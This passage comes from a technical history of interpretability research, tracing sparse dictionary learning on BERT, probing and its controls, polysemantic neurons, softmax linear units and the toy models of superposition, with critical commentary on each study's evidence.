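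Sobroza and colleagues also claimed that their codes were easier to interpret, but they based this mainly on Faruqui and colleagues' results with word vectors. They didn't report what any single unit stood for, and after training they discarded the decoder, and the dictionary with it. Gábor Berend took up the same task in a 2020 paper on sparse contextualized representations. Sparse codes for contextual vectors therefore already existed by 2021, but they had so far been used to pick the right sense of a word.

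### One dictionary for twelve layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, wanted to see what a transformer represents. BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers. Few groups could have known the older literature better. Yubei Chen had worked on word factors in 2019 with Bruno Olshausen, a co-author of the new paper, and the fourth author, Yann LeCun, had helped to build a fast encoder for sparse codes in 2010.

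The usual tool for studying transformers was the *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict existing labels, such as parts of speech. Yun and colleagues objected that most probing tasks are too simple to reflect what a model can do, and that they make it hard to tell where in the network the model learned the information. They also pointed out that probes can only confirm structures researchers already know to look for. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it might find patterns nobody had thought of.

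Yun and colleagues used an already trained BERT model with 12 layers and kept its weights frozen. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every input token. They applied the usual model, x = Da + noise, to these vectors, allowed no negative coefficients in a, and named the directions in D *transformer factors*.

All the layers shared one dictionary because each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives, rather than replacing it, and passes the total to the next layer. Researchers now call this running total the *residual stream*. If the third layer adds a direction, it should still be there in the eighth unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Researchers can therefore use a single dictionary to track a factor through the whole network, without having to match entries across twelve separate ones.

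Training alternated between the two familiar steps. For each batch of 200 vectors, Yun and colleagues used FISTA to find the coefficients, then updated the dictionary once to improve the fit. FISTA usually converged within 300 passes, but they allowed 1,000 to be safe. Common words such as "the" would otherwise have dominated the dictionary, so they gave vectors of frequent words less weight in the dictionary update. They tried sparsity penalties from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. The run took 200,000 steps, or about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

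The algorithm processed 200 vectors a step, or 40 million in total, counting any repeats. In the appendix on the optimisation, Yun and colleagues do not give the amount of text the vectors came from or the size of the dictionary. In the method section, they say only that there are typically more directions than dimensions, which would mean more than 768. They released their code with the workshop version of the paper, so readers could look there for these details.

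One reader who did so, the blogger credwood, writes in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the training procedure in practice collected activations from every other layer. The "sentences" were passages cut to a set length, many of which begin and end mid-thought. The samples credwood quotes seem to come from an encyclopedia article about a mayor of Chicago.

### Reading the factors

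For each factor and each layer, Yun and colleagues found the 1,000 word vectors with the largest coefficients. They read these words in context to decide what the factor stood for. They also averaged the 1,000 coefficients to get an *importance score*, and plotted this score against layer to see where each factor emerged.

Some factors peaked in the early layers and then declined slowly, while others built up gradually and peaked late. The curves were fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues concluded that BERT keeps early features through to the last layer, with less weight as it adds others, and that it develops abstract features over many layers. The same plot for BERT's raw dimensions showed no pattern.

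Smooth curves are consistent with the reasoning behind the shared dictionary, but they are weak evidence of how BERT works, because a dictionary fitted to many layers at once will favour directions that those layers have in common. The name "importance score" also overstates what the score measures, which is how strongly a factor is present in the activations. A factor could be strongly present without affecting BERT's predictions.

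Most factors with an early peak stood for one sense of one word. In the main example, factor 30, the top contexts before the first layer all contained the word "left", but in several senses: someone left his family, a left hand held a robe, a quarterback played beside a left halfback. By layer 2 most of the top contexts used it as a verb, as in leaving a place, and by layer 4 all of them did. Other factors stood for "mind" as the seat of thought and "Park" as a name. One covered vegetation and responded to "tree" as well as "plant".

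Factors that peaked at later layers tended to respond to patterns spread over several words. Yun and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten such factors and counted how many of each factor's top 200 contexts at each layer fitted its description. One factor responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top contexts fitted at layers 4 and 6, where brackets and numbers alone seemed to trigger it, but 64.5% fitted at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. For a factor that responded to lists of nouns, the share rose from 8% at layer 4 to 98.5% at layer 6. For one that responded to misfortunes, such as deaths, injuries and frostbite, it was already 94% by layer 4. The least consistent of the ten, which responded to institutions followed by their abbreviation, reached only 63%.

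Yun and colleagues called it mysterious that BERT should represent several of these patterns. The choice of text may partly explain it. Encyclopedia articles are full of converted units, football seasons written as "2001–02" and American towns followed by their state, and each of those has a factor among the ten. A dictionary describes a network's activations on the text the researcher feeds it, so different text might have produced a different list.

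A third group of factors responded to structure across a long stretch of text. Factor 297 was active when a passage repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were. A song title appeared twice in one example, and a phrase about airline passengers appeared three times in another. Factor 322 responded to the opening of a biography, which combines a name, a date of birth, family relations and a career.

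The importance scores of these factors looked like those of the sentence patterns, so Yun and colleagues had to separate the two groups by hand. They used LIME, a general method for explaining the output of any classifier, to see which words affected a factor's activation. They repeatedly hid random words in a passage, recorded how the activation changed, and fitted a linear model that gave each word a weight. In the biography example, all the expected elements had high weights.

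### How good the labels were

Examples in the 2021 paper's appendix suggest that its labels sometimes did not describe the real pattern. Templeton had warned of this risk.

Yun and colleagues labelled factor 33 "light", meaning the natural agent that makes things visible. About half of the fifteen contexts they list for it at layer 4 use the word in some other way, including a light-brown car, a light-industrial building, a toy company called Early Light, and characters shown in a sympathetic light. In the workshop version, they changed their claim that all the top words in their examples had a single sense, saying instead that "nearly all" did, and called one of the contexts for "light" a rare exception.

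The label for factor 99, "past tense", seems too broad. In all fifteen of its contexts, a critic, publisher or ratings body is judging or releasing something. For example, *Rolling Stone* ranks a song, a guide ranks a restaurant, and a record company releases a single. The factor looks more like a feature for reports of how the press and the entertainment business treated a work, though BERT may well represent the past tense elsewhere.

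Yun and colleagues ran a better test on factor 35, which they labelled "consecutive adjectives". They wrote several variations of the context that activated it most at layer 8, a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They also tried two new sentences.

| Text | Activation of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original review | 9.5 |
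| Other favourable adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues read these numbers as confirmation, because texts closer to the pattern gave higher activations. That is broadly right, but the label doesn't explain why the neutral version has a lower activation than the version with three adjectives removed, even though its run of adjectives is longer. The factor seems to respond to opinionated language as well as to strings of adjectives, and most of its top contexts do come from reviews.

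This result is useful even though the label is imprecise. A researcher who read only the top contexts could not have separated the two explanations, because reviews contain both strong opinions and strings of adjectives. Yun and colleagues wrote new sentences, which gave them evidence that could count against their own description, but they report the test in detail for only one factor.

The more basic worry is that the paper shows only a small number of factors, so readers cannot tell what share of the whole dictionary is intelligible. Yun and colleagues acknowledged the danger of cherry-picking and built a website where anyone could look through more factors. Readers can use it to check for bad factors, but it does not provide a score for the dictionary as a whole. The intrusion test, which Subramanian and colleagues had run on randomly chosen dimensions, could have provided one.

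### The test on "left"

Olshausen and Field could compare their results with recordings from real cells, but a dictionary learned on a language model has no such reference. Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus as a partial substitute. It is a collection of English texts in which people have marked each word's part of speech.

They collected the sentences that contain "left" and split them by whether it was a verb. At layer 0, factor 30 was on average no more active for the verb than for other uses. A gap appeared at layer 2, and by layer 4 the factor's activations for the two groups barely overlapped. A simple classifier using only the activation of factor 30 at layer 4 could then classify "left" as a verb or not. *Precision* here is the share of words classified as verbs that were verbs, and *recall* is the share of actual verbs that were identified.

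| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part-of-speech tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

The algorithm learned factor 30 without any information about grammar, yet one number separated the verb from everything else so well. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a learned direction can match a category linguists had defined independently.

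The comparison with the other two methods is less impressive than it looks. Yun and colleagues contrast factor 30 with classifiers "trained with supervised data", but their own classifier also needed labelled examples to learn its decision boundary. It handled only one word, using a factor they had chosen because it seemed to represent the right sense of that word, whereas the taggers have to handle every word in the language. The lead over fine-tuned BERT is 0.2 percentage points, with no reported margin of error, so it is best to treat the two as equal.

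A comparison with BERT's raw activations would have been more informative. Layer 4 might represent the difference between the verb and the other uses so clearly that any reasonable method would find it. A classifier trained on all 768 dimensions would have shown how much information the activations contained about this difference, and one trained on the best single dimension would have shown what the dictionary added. Yun and colleagues examined individual dimensions and found them not meaningful, but don't report a score for them on this test.

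The test also doesn't show that BERT uses factor 30. In all of the paper's experiments, Yun and colleagues changed the text or selected different text, then observed a factor. To find out whether BERT relies on the factor, they would have had to remove it from the activations and check whether BERT's predictions changed. Chen and Olshausen had already edited word vectors in 2019. Unlike a table of word vectors, BERT has later layers that such an edit would have affected.

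### The 2021 and 2023 methods compared

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe their approach as similar to the one from 2021. They worked mainly on two small Pythia language models.

| | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT, 12 layers | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
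| Activations | Residual stream, layers pooled | Mainly residual stream, one layer at a time |
| Algorithm | Non-negative sparse coding with FISTA | Sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty |
| Training data | 200,000 batches of 200 vectors | Typically 5 to 50 million vectors, used one to three times |
| Dictionary size | Not given; typically more than 768 | Half to eight times the activation's width (512 or 1,024) |
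| Training time | About 2 days on a 1080 Ti | Under an hour on an A40 |
| Scoring | People read the top contexts | Language models wrote and tested descriptions |
| Interventions | Changes to the text | Changes to the activations |
| Stated purpose | Visualise what BERT represents | Reverse engineer models, partly for safety |

The mathematics hardly differs, since both groups used the L1 objective and allowed no negative coefficients. The amounts of data are also of the same order of magnitude. The autoencoder's single pass partly explains its shorter training time, although the A40 is also a faster card.

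The main differences are in the tests. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature they scored, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was the feature's *automated interpretability score*, which they could compare across methods, including raw dimensions, random directions and principal components. The 2021 paper contains no such comparison.

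Cunningham and colleagues also edited activations in two ways. In *ablation*, they removed a feature and observed which next words became less likely. In *activation patching*, they replaced the values of some features with those from a different sentence and measured how far the model's output moved towards its output for that sentence. Such experiments can show that a feature affects the model's output.

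The two groups also had different purposes, which may explain why their tests differed. Yun and colleagues presented dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement probes, so it was reasonable to stop at a website and some well-chosen examples. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know how a model computes its output, so they had to show that their features take part in the computation.

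The title of the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues uses "superposition" in its ordinary mathematical meaning, a weighted sum. They did not propose superposition as *Toy Models of Superposition* later defined it, or offer it as the reason why single dimensions made no sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared eighteen months after their preprint, so researchers did not need its theory to run the method on a transformer and find intelligible directions. The theory might still have given others a reason to care about the result.

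### Reception, 2021 to 2023

The paper received some publicity. Synced (2021), a technology news site, covered it on 5 April, about a week after the preprint. The article introduced it as the work of "a Yann LeCun team" and presented the method as a way to visualise what transformers represent. The paper appeared on 10 June 2021 at Deep Learning Inside Out, an online workshop on extracting knowledge from deep networks. By March 2022, the method had a section in a textbook for practitioners, the second edition of *Transformers for Natural Language Processing* (Rothman, 2022).

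All of this attention came from people interested in language processing or in machine learning generally. The method later became popular in a separate community, *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to reverse engineer how networks compute their outputs.

In the post, credwood called the 2021 paper "the most promising work to date in the very nascent field of mechanistic interpretability". The post is undated, but credwood mentioned the Pythia models, which date from 2023, and wrote that Anthropic's public results were still limited to toy models. credwood had adapted the paper's code to GPT-style models and wanted to learn dictionaries at more points inside each layer, but lacked the computing power to train them.

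Cunningham and colleagues cited the 2021 paper as one of a few earlier works that had learned dictionaries of sparse features in already trained models. But they say their motivation came from a different work, an interim report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues that set out to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders.

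## Why interpretability researchers worked on neurons and probes, 2020 to 2022

When Yun and colleagues published their dictionary for BERT in March 2021, two groups were already trying to work out what neural networks represent. Language researchers trained probes, and a smaller group, who had started with image networks, studied neurons one at a time. Both groups described the flaws of their own methods in print and put most of their effort into fixing them.

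### Probes and their limits

Training a probe leaves the network unchanged. If the probe accurately predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech, on new text, the activation must contain some information about that label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 studies of word vectors. In March 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) called probing "the most common approach" for linking activations to linguistic properties.

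A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took activations from ELMo and a standard task with 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

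| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The check also changed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy.

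Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the property. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method and describes attempts to get around it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, for example, repeatedly trained linear probes, removed from the activations whatever the probes had relied on, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing a property that probes could predict well did not always make these predictions much worse. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2018, when they used a probe to adjust a model's activations and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

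Probing requires a researcher to choose the property in advance. Yun and colleagues also raised this limit, and it is the one that matters most for dictionary learning. Belinkov points out that it restricts the work to properties that somebody has labelled in a dataset, often only in English, and that the researcher already expects to matter. He describes a 2020 attempt to avoid this restriction, in which Julian Michael and two colleagues had a probe form its own clusters of activations while it learned to predict a known property. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others were categories that standard datasets don't label.

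Belinkov called that attempt "isolated" in an article he revised in July 2021, four months after Yun and colleagues' preprint. Dictionary learning isn't a form of probing, so he didn't need to cover it, but the word "isolated" suggests that few language researchers were looking for unlabelled categories. Many had specific questions, such as whether a model represents syntax. A probe answers such questions directly, whereas a dictionary gives a long list of directions that someone then has to interpret. Researchers could also address the known flaws of probing without abandoning the method, by using simpler probes, control tasks and interventions.

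### Reading neurons in image networks

The second group called its programme *circuits*. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, set it out in *Zoom In*, published on 10 March. They proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells, by examining small parts closely and then tracing the connections between them. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

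In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and his colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that they correspond to directions, meaning any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. This definition includes the kind of directions that dictionary learning finds. In practice, they usually treated single neurons as the features because, after thousands of hours of study, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable.

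Olah and colleagues had very good evidence for some neurons. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images generated to excite these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons respond to artificial curves at the expected angle, and when a researcher rotates an image, one neuron stops firing as the neuron for the next angle starts. The weights leading into the neurons form an understandable procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons use their output to detect circles and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers could set all the weights by hand and get neurons that behaved much like the originals. Yun and colleagues had much weaker evidence for their BERT factors, which came mainly from reading text that activated each factor.

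Some neurons were hard to interpret this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no visual feature common to all three. They called such neurons polysemantic and described them as a major challenge, because the possible meanings multiply across connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

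Olah and colleagues also explained why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The network then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car neuron. They named this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They also noted that a high-dimensional space has many nearly perpendicular directions, which leaves room for the extra features.

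The main parts of the superposition hypothesis were therefore in print 30 months before *Toy Models of Superposition*. Olah and colleagues had described why a network would use superposition, a condition under which it works, and the geometry that makes it possible. But they inferred this from a circuit in a trained network, and had not shown in a controlled experiment that superposition arises for the reason they gave.

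They hoped either to "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They didn't say how to unfold a network, but for both ideas they pointed to research on *disentanglement*, which tries to separate the factors that vary in a dataset. That research was unhelpful because, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) later explained, disentanglement methods typically look for as many factors as the space has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more.

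People who understood sparse dictionary learning were close to the work on InceptionV1. Gabriel Goh, who had applied sparse coding to activations in 2016, co-wrote *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* acknowledges Bruno Olshausen's comments and support, and Olah had presented its ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. A more likely reason for the delay than ignorance of the method is that InceptionV1 had enough readable neurons to keep the group busy, so they could leave the others for later.

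### Why some layers favour neurons

Researchers have good reason to start with neurons in only some parts of a network. If only addition and matrix multiplication come before and after an activation, a researcher could rotate every activation, build the reverse rotation into the next matrix, and get exactly the same output from the network. The rotation would change the individual entries of each activation, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean something. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a *non-privileged basis*. Word vectors and the residual stream of a transformer both have one.

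This changes when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, the layer has a *privileged basis*, whose axes are the neurons. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

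A transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each MLP layer takes the residual stream as input, computes its neurons' activations with a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream.

The choice of layer helps explain who used dictionaries. Researchers who studied word vectors had to search for directions because they had no neurons to read, and so did Yun and colleagues, who studied the residual stream. The circuits researchers wanted to follow a computation through its nonlinear steps, where the neurons were obvious candidates for meaningful directions. Readable neurons would also have been the best outcome for them, because nobody would have needed to search for directions, and because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes its effect easy to work out.

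By 2022, Olah and several colleagues had turned to language models at the AI company Anthropic. Their first results came from small transformers with no MLP layers, which they rewrote so that they could study the weights without interpreting the activations in between. This method fails on models with MLP layers because those layers apply a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues report that they made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model "despite significant effort", and that polysemantic neurons seemed to be an especially severe problem in language models.

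### Changing the network to suit the reader

In their discussion of earlier work, Elhage and colleagues mention dictionary learning and credit sparse coding with "strikingly interpretable features". But they expected preventing superposition during training to be easier than undoing it afterwards. On 27 June 2022 they published an attempt to prevent it.

They replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with a *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU:

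SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share preserves large numbers and shrinks small ones beside them, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

The function also weakens features that are spread over several neurons rather than concentrated in one. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU shortens the first only slightly, to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but reduces the second to a quarter of its length, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

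Used alone, SoLU made neurons seem much more interpretable, but models that used it performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added *LayerNorm*, a standard operation that rescales a whole vector to a fixed size. The models then matched ordinary ones to within about 5% in effective size, from the smallest to one with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

"Softmax Linear Units" tested interpretability by comparing SoLU models with ordinary models at five sizes, using 60 random neurons from each model. For each neuron, some of the paper's authors spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

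SoLU with an extra LayerNorm raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 tested from each model. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the increase was smaller. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or the method may work less well at that size. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the other two kinds of model, so some of the improvement may have come from the LayerNorm.

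SoLU did help researchers interpret layers that they had previously been unable to interpret. In early layers, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to a number only when it was a count of people. In a one-layer model, a neuron responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like a random string of letters and digits, and raised the probability that the model would predict more base64.

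However, the LayerNorm that restored performance also seems to have allowed superposition again. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but if no stronger feature is present, the whole vector is small and LayerNorm scales it back up. Such a feature can still affect the model's output while looking negligible to anyone who reads the neurons before the rescaling. One author sorted around a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" in descriptions of body parts. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to that meaning after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others, and that researchers could wrongly believe they had understood everything.

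The researchers later lost confidence in their measure as well. According to a note added to "Softmax Linear Units", a neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped this would predict the neuron's behaviour in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore better evidence that SoLU cleaned up neurons' strongest activations than that it removed polysemanticity.

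### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

After SoLU, the team still saw changing the network as a viable approach. Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition* listed dictionary learning as one of three possible strategies for dealing with superposition, but Elhage and colleagues still expected that models without superposition could be built, though they would perform somewhat worse. They thought that even a poorly performing model of this kind would be valuable for research, because researchers could use it to learn what the true features were.

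By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that training models without superposition could not make each neuron respond to only one kind of thing. They had forced models to use fewer neurons at a time, and in the extreme case allowed only one to be active. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

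They explained the result with a small example. Suppose a text contains one of four equally likely features at a time, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Language models train on *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly whenever A occurs, and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, it divides its probability equally among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, whether the neuron is on or off, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

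This is because cross-entropy loss is lower when a neuron carries more information. An on/off neuron carries the most when it is on half the time, and one that fires for A alone is on only a quarter of the time. The result depends on how common the features are. If A occurred half the time and the other three shared the rest equally, the neuron that fires for A alone would have the lower loss, 0.55 against 0.61. But most features of text are much rarer than one in four, so a neuron that fires for just one of them would almost always be off and carry very little information.

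In the same example, the two arrangements tie if the loss is squared error, which sparse autoencoders use. With a score of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, both have an average squared error of 0.5. A penalty on activity then favours the pure neuron, which is active half as often. Bricken and colleagues argue more generally that models trained on squared error do not necessarily have this problem. A sparsity penalty may therefore separate features in a dictionary learned after the language model is trained, even though forcing sparsity on the model itself does not.

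### What this route cost and taught

Bricken and colleagues say only that they spent "a significant amount of time" on changing the network. *Softmax Linear Units* and *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared fifteen months apart. Work on SoLU must have begun some time before the first paper, and dictionary learning was under way in parallel for part of the period before the second. A reasonable guess is that this approach took a year or more of one team's main effort. It can't explain the whole delay, since nothing Anthropic did prevented other groups from following Yun and colleagues.

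When Anthropic's interpretability team turned to dictionary learning, it first tried the method on very simple networks that classify handwritten digits, which it expected to be easier than language models. Adam Jermyn and colleagues describe this in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the team publishes its work.

Researchers learned some things from this work that would have been hard to learn from dictionaries alone. A dictionary algorithm returns a list of directions for any set of vectors, so the list by itself is poor evidence that a network stores features in superposition. The SoLU activation function discouraged superposition, and networks that used it performed worse. Adding LayerNorm gave them a way to use superposition again, and performance recovered. Elhage and colleagues considered this the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis, though only circumstantial.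 They had originally added LayerNorm to help with training and the scale of the activations, and those benefits could explain part of the recovery.

The doubts about their measure also applied to dictionaries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined the full range of each feature's activations in their own dictionary, including the weak ones.

SoLU also gave researchers something to compare a dictionary with. The one-layer SoLU models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. When Bricken and colleagues learned a dictionary on an ordinary one-layer model, they found features for all three. Because two different methods had found the same features in different models, the features are less likely to be artifacts of either method. The base64 feature turned up so reliably that the team used it to check whether a new dictionary had trained properly.

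## Toy Models of Superposition and what it added, September 2022

By mid-2022 superposition was a well-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, but nobody had demonstrated it clearly. Olah and his colleagues had inferred it in 2020 from a circuit in an image network, and the SoLU models gave only circumstantial evidence. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, dated 14 September 2022, a team from Anthropic and Harvard avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had made up.

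### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with one neuron for every feature, and asked whether a smaller network could store its activations. Each data point is a list x of n invented features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, because some features help a real network more than others. They assumed features were sparse because most spots in a photograph contain no dog's head and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and they cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper in support.

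The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first step squeezes the n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. The second step tries to recover the features. It takes the inner product of h with each direction, adds a constant from the list b, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by importance:

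L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The toy model's equation, h = Wx, is the dictionary-learning equation x = Da without the noise, written in different letters. In the toy model, h is the activation, W is the dictionary and x is the sparse code. However, the researcher supplies the code, and training chooses the dictionary.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can keep both by giving them opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. If it keeps both and only the first feature is active, at 0.6, then h is 0.6, the inner products are 0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU turns them into 0.6 and 0, which matches the input. If the second feature is also active, at 0.5, then h is 0.1 and the output is 0.1 and 0, so both features are off by 0.5.

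Which arrangement is better depends on the probability p = 1 − S that each feature is active. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the expected error is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If it uses opposite directions and no constant, errors arise only when both features are active, and the expected error is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. With both importances at 1, opposite directions give the lower error when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, their error is about a ninth of the error from dropping the feature. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, superposition has the lower error only when p is below 0.16.

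The best arrangement therefore gives the second feature no direction just above the threshold and a full one just below it. Elhage and colleagues called this abrupt switch a phase change, and found it both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks.

The sharpness of the change seems to depend on the details. In a comment printed with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature case without the constant b and found that in one region the best weights shift smoothly as sparsity rises. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had reproduced several of the experiments, reported that the boundaries look quite different with other nonlinear functions. The main result, that sparse features lead to superposition, held in several independent replications.

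### Five features in two dimensions

The paper opens with a slightly larger example, in which the network has to store five features of different importance in a plane.

| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| Features always active | The two most important features, at right angles |
| Each feature zero 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
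| Each feature zero 90% of the time | All five, as the corners of a pentagon |

The pentagon is the first arrangement in which features interfere even when only one is active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. It also produces a reading of about −0.81 for each of the other two features, which the ReLU removes. The trained networks add a small negative constant to reduce the positive false readings, and use slightly longer directions to compensate.

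A network without the ReLU never does this. However sparse the features, it stores the m most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest, much as principal components analysis would. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by adapting an earlier result on linear networks, in which the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first part falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, and a single active feature at value 1, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds nothing to the loss. This is why opposite pairs appear first, and why three equally important and equally sparse features are best stored in a plane as directions 120 degrees apart, where every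 overlap is −0.5. When features are very sparse, two or more are rarely active at once, so the single-feature case dominates.

Larger networks behaved the same way. With 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of real models and partly a quirk of the set-up, but dictionary learning doesn't depend on it.

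Another experiment, more relevant to dictionary learning, tested features that always appear together. The network places two such features at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. If the features are less sparse, it merges them into one direction that represents their sum. A dictionary learned from those activations could at best recover the merged direction, because the activations no longer contain the information needed to separate the two features.

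### From storage to neurons

The models so far applied no nonlinear function to their hidden values, which makes those values comparable to word vectors or a transformer's residual stream. The circuits researchers were mostly interested in neurons, so Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU on its hidden layer. They now let features be negative as well as positive, and trained the network to output each feature's absolute value.

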